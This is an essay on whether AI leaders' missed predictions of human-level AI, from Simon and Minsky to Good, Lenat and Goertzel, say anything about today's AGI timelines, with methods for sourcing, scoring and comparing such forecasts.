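# Past schedule predictions by AI project leaders as evidence about AGI timelines

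## What a record of missed dates is supposed to show

Researchers have been publicly predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the late 1950s, and many of the predicted years have passed. Some people treat those misses as evidence about the dates that researchers and company heads give today. They argue that if someone said human-level AI would come by a certain year and it did not, that person's new date deserves little belief. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes this argument in a list of more than a dozen items: some of the well-known people who now make aggressive predictions also made aggressive predictions in the past, and those were wrong.

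AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks a human can. Authors define it differently, and the definition can decide whether a prediction came true. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, either as a date or as a probability for each date. An announced date is a date or span of years that a project leader gave in public for a stated result. A track record is all the past predictions by one person that anyone can find, together with their outcomes. The two or three misses that people like to retell are at best a sample of a track record, and probably not a fair one.

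Doug Lenat and Ben Goertzel are often cited as examples. Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought that computers mainly lacked common sense, and that people would have to supply it by writing down millions of everyday facts in a form a machine could reason with. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) includes his story about a 1980s program that diagnosed his Chevy with measles. He started his project, Cyc, in 1984, when he joined a research centre in Austin, Texas (AAAI, 2023), and worked on it until he died in August 2023. Goertzel has led a series of AGI projects since the late 1990s: the company Webmind, then Novamente, the open-source project OpenCog, and SingularityNET. Both men missed dates they had announced. Goertzel still makes forecasts, so part of his record can't be judged yet.

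Another version of the argument concerns the whole field. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that today's projections are therefore likely to be too optimistic as well. This version draws on a larger sample, but it is a weaker basis for judging any one person because it relies on what other people predicted, often before that person was born.

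### Three claims behind one date

When a project leader names a year, listeners may take it as any of three claims. A project schedule is a prediction of when the leader's own team will produce something. A field forecast is a prediction of when anyone will. A judgement of method is a claim that a certain approach will eventually succeed, with no year attached. In the plain argument, a missed project schedule counts as a failure of everything the leader believes.

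An invented example shows how someone can miss a project schedule and still be right about the field and the method. Marta starts a company in 2000 to build a machine that picks strawberries as fast as a farm worker. She tells her investors that it will do so by 2004, and that if her company fails, somebody else's machine will do it by 2015. She also thinks the picking arm should steer by camera, while most of her rivals favor pressure sensors. In 2005 the company runs out of money, with a machine that picks at a third of a worker's speed. In 2013 a firm on another continent starts selling one that keeps up with a worker, and it steers by camera. Marta's company never met its goal, but her field forecast held with two years to spare, and she was right about the method. Her company's failure was perhaps a good reason not to invest in her, but a grower who therefore ignored her views on strawberry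 picking would have made a mistake.

The investor's question does some work in this story. Without it Marta could not consistently have held both dates with confidence, because if her own machine works by 2004 then some machine works by 2004. In general, for any year T,

P(anyone succeeds by T) ≥ P(my project succeeds by T).

A leader who is 80% sure that their own team will build AGI by some year has to be at least 80% sure that AGI will exist by that year. So a project schedule for AGI itself implies a forecast for the field, and both fail if nobody has built AGI by that year. The schedule can fail without the field forecast failing if the leader gave a fallback date, as Marta did, or if the announced date was for a stage of the project well short of AGI. The second case is common enough in long-running projects that one has to check exactly what the leader promised before counting a miss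 against their view of the field.

Errors about a project can also bias forecasts of AGI. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) compared predictions made since 2000 and found that the median date among people working specifically on AGI was eighteen years earlier than among other AI researchers. One explanation she offered was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Someone who is too hopeful about their own AGI project will therefore predict AGI too early. She also gave two other explanations. AGI researchers may see something in their work that others have not yet noticed, which would be a reason to give their predictions more weight. Or people who already think AGI is near may be the ones who choose to work on it, in which case the gap would not show who is right.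 Grace did not think the shape of the data could distinguish between these explanations.

The judgement of method is the hardest of the three to score, because dates alone can't settle it. A team with the right idea can still miss its dates because it has too little money, or because the idea needs computers that nobody will build for another twenty years. People who know how Cyc turned out still disagree about the idea behind it. In Lenat's obituary (Dignity Memorial, 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote a last paper with him, says, "He never completely succeeded. But he showed us at least part of the way." Garfinkel (2022) calls Cyc a clear dead end in a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Neither remark should carry much weight, since obituaries are meant to be kind and footnotes to be brief, but the disagreement is about the method, and Lenat's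 dates would not resolve it.

Project leaders tend to present timing and method together. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, the abstract of a talk from shortly after November 2006, Lenat promised to tell the audience what "the timetable – and the path – realistically are" for achieving AI. A listener could accept the path and reject the timetable, but the reverse would be harder because the timetable presumably depended on the path.

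The plain argument starts from a claim about a person, such as the claim that Lenat was too optimistic in the past. From this it draws a conclusion about whether a particular method will reach AGI, which is an object-level claim, meaning a claim about AI itself. Most of the dispute over the argument is about whether that step is legitimate.

Some schedules are conditional, usually on funding. A leader might predict success within five years if somebody provides twenty million dollars. If nobody provides the money, the five years never start, and a critic who counts the date as a miss is scoring a prediction the leader did not make. However, a leader whose dates all depend on funding that never arrives can go a whole career without being wrong, so such a record is little evidence of either good or bad judgement about AI.

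Real lists of failed predictions usually mix all these kinds. Garfinkel's candid post about Eliezer Yudkowsky is a good example. Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was saying publicly by 2022 that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel collected his older statements to show that he had been dramatic and overconfident before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, which is a field forecast, but for a field other than AI. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, which is a project schedule. In 2008 he pictured a small team making the decisive advance with a few deep insights and very little computing power, which is mostly a judgement of method.

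Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the bad examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Whether such different examples can be counted together depends on what they are meant to show. All three seem relevant to whether Yudkowsky tends to be too sure of dramatic claims. But the nanotechnology guess is weaker evidence of how well he dates AI milestones, and only one of the three examples is about AI and gives a year.

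### The record or the argument

A project leader's date rests largely on private judgements about what the code can do this month, how good the team is, and which problems will turn out to be easy. Outsiders cannot inspect these judgements, so some rely on track records instead. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how a layperson can choose between specialists who disagree, considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He thinks track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence".

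The other four all have weaknesses. A layperson often cannot tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, or whether they support the conclusion. Counting the experts on each side can mislead if they got their opinions from one another, which Goldman thinks is very common within a discipline. Credentials are evidence only of agreement with whoever granted them. Evidence of an expert's interests is easier to find and can be informative. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. A project leader who needs investors has a comparable motive to predict an early year. But nearly all project leaders share this motive, so it does not show which of them gave in to it, though their records might.

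Goldman argues that laypeople who cannot judge an expert's current answers can still judge some of the expert's past ones, because a statement can be beyond a layperson's reach at one time and within it later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether the prediction was right, but on the day itself anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe will know. Laypeople can check announced dates for AGI in the same way, at least if the leader said clearly enough what would count. Judgements of method are often harder for them to check, since it may still take a specialist, decades later, to say whether an abandoned approach could have worked.

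Goldman builds his case mainly on successes. Someone who repeatedly finds the right answer among thousands of possible ones (the drug that cures the patient, the steps that land a spacecraft on the moon) is unlikely to be guessing. Missed dates are meant to show the opposite, that a leader lacks expertise, but it isn't clear that they do, since a team can miss a date because its sponsor pulled out as well as because its leader misunderstood the problem. Goldman adds that laypeople can only occasionally get hold of a record at all.

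There is some evidence that an outsider judging AI forecasts has little to go on besides the record of past predictions. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predicted dates for the creation of AI. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. If expertise made no visible difference to those dates, an outsider seems to have little reason to take a new one on trust.

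The opposite position is that all this changes the subject. Whether a method leads to AGI depends on the method, and the inventor's past optimism is not a fact about the method. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Yudkowsky himself, gives this a more careful form. In its opening scenario a famous geologist and a juvenile delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks, without giving any reasons. The listener, Arthur, thinks the geologist's statement 90% likely to be true and the delinquent's 10%, and that seems sensible, because who is speaking is all Arthur has to go on. In the next scenario two other speakers explain themselves at length, one with detailed arguments and references and the other with several leaps of faith. Now Arthur can judge the reasons. Yudkowsky's thesis is that once he knows the arguments fully, he has very little left to learn from who made them.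 With H for the claim, A for the full argument and S for the speaker's standing, that is roughly

P(H | A, S) ≈ P(H | A).

On this view a track record is a stand-in for people who have not read the argument, and the remedy is to read it.

Another objection is that judging people by their records penalizes the wrong ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel under the post, wrote that in a new domain "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with clean records never made a large claim in public, often because they had no early insight to base one on. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but advised correcting for that and still taking his ideas seriously. People also learn from failed predictions. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the failure of early optimism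 had made them cautious. If a forecaster has already allowed for past misses, an audience that discounts the forecast for the same misses is counting them twice.

Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having probabilities that deserve unusual weight, and that his post was only about how much weight the probabilities deserve. He thought arguments and track records both deserve discussion, since non-experts form their views from a mixture of the two.

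So the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. They still differ partly over how much of a technical argument an outsider like Arthur can follow, since an argument he cannot assess cannot replace the track record as evidence for him. It is also unclear how often leaders have an argument for the date at all. A leader may have a long and serious case that the design will work, but no comparable case that it will take five years rather than twenty-five.

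### Working through a record

Testing any of this means examining a particular person's record, which takes four steps. The first is to find the person's statements, in the original documents where possible, because quotations become more definite as people repeat them. The second is to score each statement by working out what the person promised, by when and on what condition, and whether it happened. The third is to correct for selection, since spectacular misses are easier to remember than modest forecasts that came true, and leaders who never named a year do not appear at all. The fourth is to compare the scores with those of other forecasters from the same period. If everyone who made a forecast in 1990 was wrong by about the same amount, being wrong shows little about any one of them. It makes sense to ask how far the record should change anyone's belief in the date the person gives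 now only after these steps are done.

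## Finding the predictions and checking the originals

Whoever builds the list should decide who belongs on it before looking at how anyone's predictions turned out. Lenat and Goertzel come to mind easily, partly because their dates passed, and a list built outward from them will probably fill up with similar cases. A written rule would help, such as including everyone who led a project for at least three years between 1980 and 2020, if the project's own documents named human-level AI as the goal. Some of those people will never have given a date, and they should stay on the list with an empty record. Other cases will be hard to classify, such as a company that took up the goal only after its founder had left. Most of these have no correct answer, but deciding them before scoring starts makes it harder to choose the answer that favors a particular result.

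The searcher should also look in the same kinds of places for each person, for about as long, and record searches that found nothing. Somebody who spends two weeks on Goertzel and an afternoon on a less famous rival will probably find more missed dates for Goertzel, even if the rival missed just as many. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong made a similar request of people who reused his collection of AI predictions, asking them to decide in advance how they would turn a statement into a year.

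### Where the dates are

Leaders talk differently to different audiences, so the search has to cover papers, talks, funding appeals and interviews. Papers may yield little, since Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no statement about how quickly the field was expected to progress. Funding appeals are more promising because sponsors want to know what their money will buy and by when. These appeals are also likely to include conditions, such as a minimum staff or budget, but they give leaders the most reason to name an early year. Interviews are a good source of dates, but the leader's words have been relayed by a reporter.

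For each statement the searcher should copy the exact wording and note the date, the audience and any condition. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good shows why the date matters. Muehlhauser traced four of his estimates:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, provided that anyone managed it within a century.
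- In 1962 he named 1978 as the year for machines that could take over the most difficult problems of science.
- In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that a machine far beyond any human intellect would exist before the end of the twentieth century.
- In 1970 he put such a machine at about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Someone with only Good's 1962 estimate would record a miss in 1978, while someone with only his 1965 estimate would have to wait until 2000 to check it. All four estimates together show that his central date moved sixteen years later in the eight years from 1962 to 1970. His target varied slightly each time, which is a reason to copy the words as well as the year.

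A paper may also report someone else's estimate. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that a study group on the Air Force's research needs had given 1980 as the earliest that machines alone would do much thinking of military significance. Licklider himself expected people and computers to work in close partnership for about fifteen years before that, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". An entry reading "Licklider: 1980" would attribute the group's estimate to him and omit his doubts about it.

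### Minsky in *Life* magazine

In November 1970 *Life* ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". According to Darrach, Minsky added that the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would be a genius a few months later. If Minsky said this, his prediction had proved badly wrong by 1978.

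According to the historical accounts that Muehlhauser collected, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and, in an interview published in 1997, called the quotation "made up". Pamela McCorduck's history of AI also quotes Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach while Darrach was preparing the article. Raphael said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that Darrach wrote about watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had been changing computers and had not given him a demonstration.

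The article also contains factual errors. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment and some basic instructions, Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, remarked that the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors. A misspelled name is poor evidence that a quotation is false, since careful writers misspell names too. The moon claim is more troubling, because a reporter who exaggerated that much about a robot might also have exaggerated a conversation.

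None of this proves that Darrach misquoted Minsky. Raphael's complaint was about the robot and about quotations in general, and he does not seem to have witnessed the conversation between the two men. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anybody had a copy of the rebuttal. But Crevier reports that Minsky objected as soon as he saw the words in print, years before the prediction could fail, so he was not simply disowning it because it had turned out wrong.

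Minsky's later memory of what he believed in 1970 is weaker evidence than his denial. In the 1997 interview he said he had been a realist and had agreed with his fellow pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. The field had turned cautious by 1977, so Minsky may have been remembering a view he adopted later.

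His statements at the time were bolder. In 1961 he suggested that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The 1967 sentence is the better one to put in Minsky's record, because he wrote and published it himself. It is also much less extreme than the *Life* quotation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the 1967 prediction was for the 1990s, so Minsky would have had to cut his estimate by more than half in three years to say what Darrach reported. People sometimes change their minds that fast, but the size of the change is another reason to doubt the quotation. It can stay on the list with a note that Minsky denied it, as long as whoever uses the list checks whether any conclusion depends on it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*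 (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the article under Darrach's name as an example of someone claiming that AI was just around the corner, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No one disputes that he wrote this, but the sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980, and those who quote it usually leave out what follows. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. He listed some forms of manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services in which people need to meet face to face.

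Comparative advantage is the economic idea that it can make sense to give a job to someone who is worse at it, if the better worker has something more valuable to do. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. If there are too few machines for both tasks, it makes sense for the machines to do the accounts and for people to dig. People can therefore keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

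Muehlhauser concludes that it is not so clear Simon was predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in surveys for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That seems right, since Simon expected people to remain the sensible choice for many jobs. The context seems to matter less if the question is about AGI. A machine technologically capable of any work a man can do sounds a lot like AGI, and Simon does not retract that claim in the rest of the passage. So the context makes his prediction more modest about the economy, but hardly more modest about what machines would be able to do. The prediction about capability was wrong, since no machine could do all the work a man can do by 1980, at any price.

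Even the year of the statement varies between sources. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, dates Simon's sentence to 1965, which moves the due date from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser lists works by Simon from both 1960 and 1965, so perhaps Simon published the passage twice. The earlier date is the better one to use because he had already committed himself to the prediction by then.

### Rules for sourcing

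Sources with fewer people between the speaker and the reader are generally better evidence of what someone said. A text that the leader wrote is best, followed by a recording or full transcript, then a reporter's quotation, and last anyone's recollection, including the leader's own. If the earliest source that can be found is a later book, the entry should be labelled second-hand. One example is the claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, which Muehlhauser takes from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

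The searcher has to read the pages around a sentence to establish what someone meant by it. The searcher should also look for the earliest publication and any later correction or denial. Doubtful statements should stay in the list with the doubt noted beside them, because if the searcher deletes them, nobody else can judge whether that was reasonable.

These checks take time, and compilers often skip them. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many published predictions, reports that secondary sources often differed from them. He also says that much of the main existing collection of AI predictions was compiled without access to primary sources.

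### The collection of 95 predictions

That collection came from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Armstrong, the institute and Muehlhauser commissioned and paid for the work. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Kaj Sotala categorized the data, and Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year. One of the 95 is Armstrong's own prediction, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted himself as a non-expert and said he no longer stood by the date.

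Experts made 62 of the predictions and non-experts made 33. Armstrong and Sotala found that two experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much more uncertain about any predicted date.

They also tested the popular joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found that it did not hold up. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor was likely to live, only 12 fell within five years of that person's expected death.

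The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, Armstrong and Sotala judged the likeness by eye from graphs, and they compared the time between each statement and its predicted date. Someone who said in 1965 that AI was twenty years away was wrong, but that doesn't make the same prediction wrong in 2010. The pattern does fit the suspicion that people say "about twenty years" out of habit.

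It is also hard to know how many of the 95 predictions are independent. One commenter on *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, the blog post that announced the paper, had the impression that predictors very rarely cite one another and that many were just guessing. Another replied that people can influence each other through background reading they don't cite. If many of the non-experts borrowed their dates from experts, the two groups' graphs would be expected to look similar, and the similarity would not show that expertise is worthless.

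*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a page first published in 2015 by the research group AI Impacts, describes an edited version of the dataset with 65 predictions. The editors removed survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, apparent duplicates, and statements that did not seem to be about general AI. They also removed data that seemed to have been gathered in a biased way, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. They added some predictions that the original had missed. A separate sheet lists most of the deleted entries, with reasons.

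The editing left the median at 2030 under Armstrong's way of assigning years. When the editors instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the median was 2037, so the method of assigning years affected the median more than the deletions did.

AI Impacts did not re-test Armstrong and Sotala's conclusions, partly because most of them rest on judgements such as whether two graphs look alike. It did find one difference over time that the original paper had not. All six predictions from before 1980 were for dates less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole set. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1.6% (one half to the sixth power). Otherwise, predictions from before and after 2000 were for dates about equally far ahead. Dividing the set further soon leaves few predictions in each group. For example, the eighteen-year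 gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, which Grace tried to explain, comes from 13 people in one group and 16 in the other.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the 65 predictions. He put about 70% of them into three clusters:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and talked to each other on mailing lists.
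- Twenty-three came from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser gives the number of remaining predictions as 29, but adding the 46 in the three clusters makes 75, not 65. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, because 46 out of 65 is 71%, which agrees with his "about 70%". Anyone who wants to use the figure should first count the rows in the spreadsheet where he sorted the predictions, which he lists among his sources.

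The Kruel interviews make up more than a third of the set. AI Impacts reports that Kruel interviewed 37 experts. They were a varied group, including a Fields medallist and a historian, but he asked them all roughly the same questions within a short period. Muehlhauser therefore finds it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. They differ from the other entries, where people mostly chose for themselves to announce a date.

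Muehlhauser also suspected that the searchers had collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and Yudkowsky was himself one of the 1990s futurists. Searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a rather different set. Muehlhauser came across several predictions in his own reading that qualified but were missing. He had helped to commission the original work, so he had no obvious motive to disparage it. He declined to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the data, and the same caution seems right for Armstrong and Sotala's results.

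The collection also leaves out evidence needed to judge one leader's track record. Its dated entries are about human-level AI, so it doesn't cover a leader's promises about the earlier stages of a project. The edited version also removes repeat predictions made within ten years of each other, which makes sense for comparing many people but hides how one person's predicted date changed. At most two of Good's four estimates could remain under that rule. Compiling the record of a leader such as Lenat or Goertzel therefore requires a fresh search.

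### Newer lists

More recent compilers have followed the people who now run or comment on AI companies. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly LessWrong post by Jessica Taylor, gathers more than fifty predictions made during 2025, including some by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Taylor recorded most of them before anyone could know how they would turn out, so she could not have picked those because they failed. She calls her selection a convenience sample and says she prefers specific predictions about the near future.

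Taylor mostly quotes people directly, which is better than paraphrasing, but the text of an entry generally gives no date, venue or audience. Some quotations have gaps where the missing words could matter. Amodei's appears as "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and readers disagreed about what kind of code he meant. One checked the transcript and still could not be sure.

Another reader asked why a prediction by the research group Forethought was dated 2035. Forethought had described a century's worth of progress in the ten years after AI became transformative, but Taylor had counted the ten years from 2025. She agreed that she had misread it and replaced the entry, but few compilers have readers who check their work this closely.

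AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that was still adding assessments in 2026, tracks 56 predictions by the forecasters Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. None of them heads a major AI laboratory, so the site is more useful as an example of how to track predictions than as a source of project leaders' dates. Each assessment comes with a warning that AI helped produce it and that readers should check the linked source before relying on it. The warning is necessary because most entries paraphrase the prediction, which can hide what kind of claim the forecaster made. For example, one entry reads that no major laboratory has made quantitative commitments about alignment work, which describes the present rather than predicting anything.

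The site handles revisions well in at least one case. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI systems would manage software tasks that take people 24 hours. In March she raised this to more than 100 hours. The entry gives both figures, so readers can still score the January forecast.

### A template for one entry

An entry can be short, like the example below, which uses Simon's sentence. It has no field for whether the prediction came true, because the person deciding how to copy a statement should not also be judging whether it failed.

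| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Name and position at the time | Herbert Simon, AI researcher |
| Words | Exact wording, with the sentences around it | "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do"; he then lists jobs in which people keep an advantage |
| Date made | Earliest known publication | 1960; one chronology gives 1965 |
| Audience | Event or publication, and who it was for | To be traced; Simon mentions a lack of time, which suggests a talk |
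| Kind of claim | Own project, the whole field, or a method | The whole field |
| Date predicted | Year or range, as stated | Within twenty years, so by 1980 |
| Condition | Funding, staff or anything else the date depends on | None in the passage |
| Source | Own text, recording, reporter or recollection | Own text, as Muehlhauser quotes it |
| Later history | Denials, corrections and revised dates | To be traced |
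| Checked | Who read the original, and when | Blank until someone has |

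## Turning a statement into a prediction that can be scored

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser quotes all three statements. The chess prediction has a deadline, 1967, and a result that anyone can check. The music prediction has the same deadline, but a grader has to decide which critics count and how much praise amounts to acceptance. The statement about the whole range of problems has no deadline, so a grader can never mark it as late.

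A grader has to settle the result, the deadline and any condition, as well as what probability the speaker gave and who decides whether the prediction came true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends ignoring a speaker's later explanations, because people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct.

### From words to an entry

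A grader may have to work out what result was predicted. One author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a grader would have to read his paper carefully to learn what counts as one. They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim. It is tempting to exaggerate the claims of people one disagrees with and to understate one's own.

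A literal grader could score I. J. Good's two forecasts differently. In 1959 he predicted a useful artificial brain. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) predicted a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Someone could argue that the first exists today and the second does not. But Good seems to have had much the same machine in mind both times, because he added in 1959 that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology.

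Some predictions have no deadline. In a 1961 discussion, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" When a prediction does have a deadline, the grader still has to decide how strictly to apply it, and allowing an extra year can turn many near misses into hits.

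Forecasters mostly express probabilities in words, if they give them at all. Good's "more probable than not" implies a probability above 50%, but that could be 55% or 90%.

A forecast's conditions can change how it should be scored. Good's 1959 estimate of twenty years applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Read literally, his range of about 1972 to 1989 was not proved wrong when 1989 passed. It will be wrong if someone builds the machine in, say, 2040, because the condition will have been met. If nobody has built it by 2059, the condition will have failed, and we can score only Good's belief that it would probably be met.

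A grader who does not want to wait can combine the two parts. Suppose "odds on" meant 60%, and Good was 80% sure that the machine would exist by 1989 if it was built within the century. Then he gave it a 48% chance of existing by 1989 (0.6 × 0.8), and a lower chance by 1979. The 60% and 80% are guesses, but anyone who scores him on the list entry "Good: 1979" may be holding him to a date he thought unlikely.

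The last choice is who grades the result, and forecasters often do it themselves. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of them. Setting the review dates in advance is good practice because it stops a forecaster from reviewing only the successful years. But Brooks is still grading his own predictions, so an outside reader should be able to repeat the grading from the original wording.

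### What a single year leaves out

The editors at AI Impacts recorded both the first year in which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not and the last year in which it implied that human-level AI was less likely than not. For "AI will arrive in about 2045", both years are 2045. If someone says only that AI will not be here by 2080, the second year is 2080 and the first is left blank.

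This rule avoids an oddity in Armstrong and Sotala's earlier rule, which turned each statement into a median date. Their rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

But the AI Impacts rule records what people said, which may be far from what they believed. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. Someone who expects AI by 2020, but is asked whether it will exist by 2060 and says yes, is recorded as predicting 2060. The recorded first probable year is therefore an upper limit on the year the speaker had in mind.

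For judging one person, the worse loss is how confident the speaker was. Someone who is 51% sure of AI by 2000 and someone who is certain of it get the same entry. Good's 1970 range of ten years either side of 1994 is recorded only as 1994, and his condition from 1959 is left out. Websites that collect failed predictions also lose this information. The *I. J. Good* page on Boys Who Cried AI quotes his 1965 sentence correctly, including "more probable than not", but then gives the predicted arrival as 2000 and the status as closed.

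Simple mistakes in handling the entries can also produce false findings. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. So the result is no longer a reason to think that expertise makes no difference to predicted dates, or that an outsider has little except track records to rely on.

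### Good's forecasts in numbers

The table below assumes that nobody has built the machine Good had in mind as of 2026. Slip is the time from the predicted date to the date the result arrived, or to 2026 if it has not arrived. The ratio is the time the result has taken so far divided by the time the speaker allowed. For Good's machine, both figures are minimums and will grow until it is built.

| Year of forecast | Good's timing | Date used | Years ahead | Slip by 2026 | Ratio |
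|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) | 1979 | 20 | 47 | 3.4 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 1978 | 16 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 1965 | More probable than not within the century | 2000 | 35 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 1970 | About 1994, plus or minus 10 (1984 to 2004) | 1994 | 24 | 32 | 2.3 |

The 1965 row looks best partly because it is a different kind of statement. Good gave a year by which the machine would probably exist, and his best single guess may have been earlier. In his other predictions, he expected the machine in 20 years, then 16, then 24.

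A grader can measure how far a person's predicted date drifts without waiting for the outcome. The engineer and blogger Dan Luu noticed such drift in the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he was giving 2029 for the same change, so his date had slipped by eighteen years in a fifteen-year period. People ought to revise a date when they learn something, but drift looks bad when the date keeps moving later and the reasoning behind it stays the same, which is Luu's complaint about Kurzweil.

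### Slip, ratio, range and Brier score

Slip is easy to understand, but it ignores how long the promise was. Simon's chess prediction allowed ten years but took forty to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the slip was thirty years and the ratio 4. Good's 1962 forecast has the same ratio with a slip of 48 years. The ratio is more useful for comparing a leader's two-year milestones with their twenty-year ones. It also suggests a rough correction, since someone whose projects usually take three times as long as promised may do so again. But it exaggerates delays on very short promises, because a demonstration promised in a week and delivered in a month also has a ratio of about 4.

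If the speaker gave ranges, a grader can count how many contained the outcome. Good gave two ranges, and both passed without the machine being built. He did not say how confident he was in them, which affects how much the misses count against him. Two misses would be surprising if he was 90% confident in each range, but not if he was 50% confident. Both ranges also concern the same machine, so the misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

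A forecaster can do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges. In 1977 John McCarthy said he believed the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take five to 500 years. That range runs to 2477 and quite possibly contains the answer, but it would not have helped anyone plan.

The Brier score deals with this by using probabilities. The grader turns each prediction into a yes-or-no question with a deadline, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages over all the questions:

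Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

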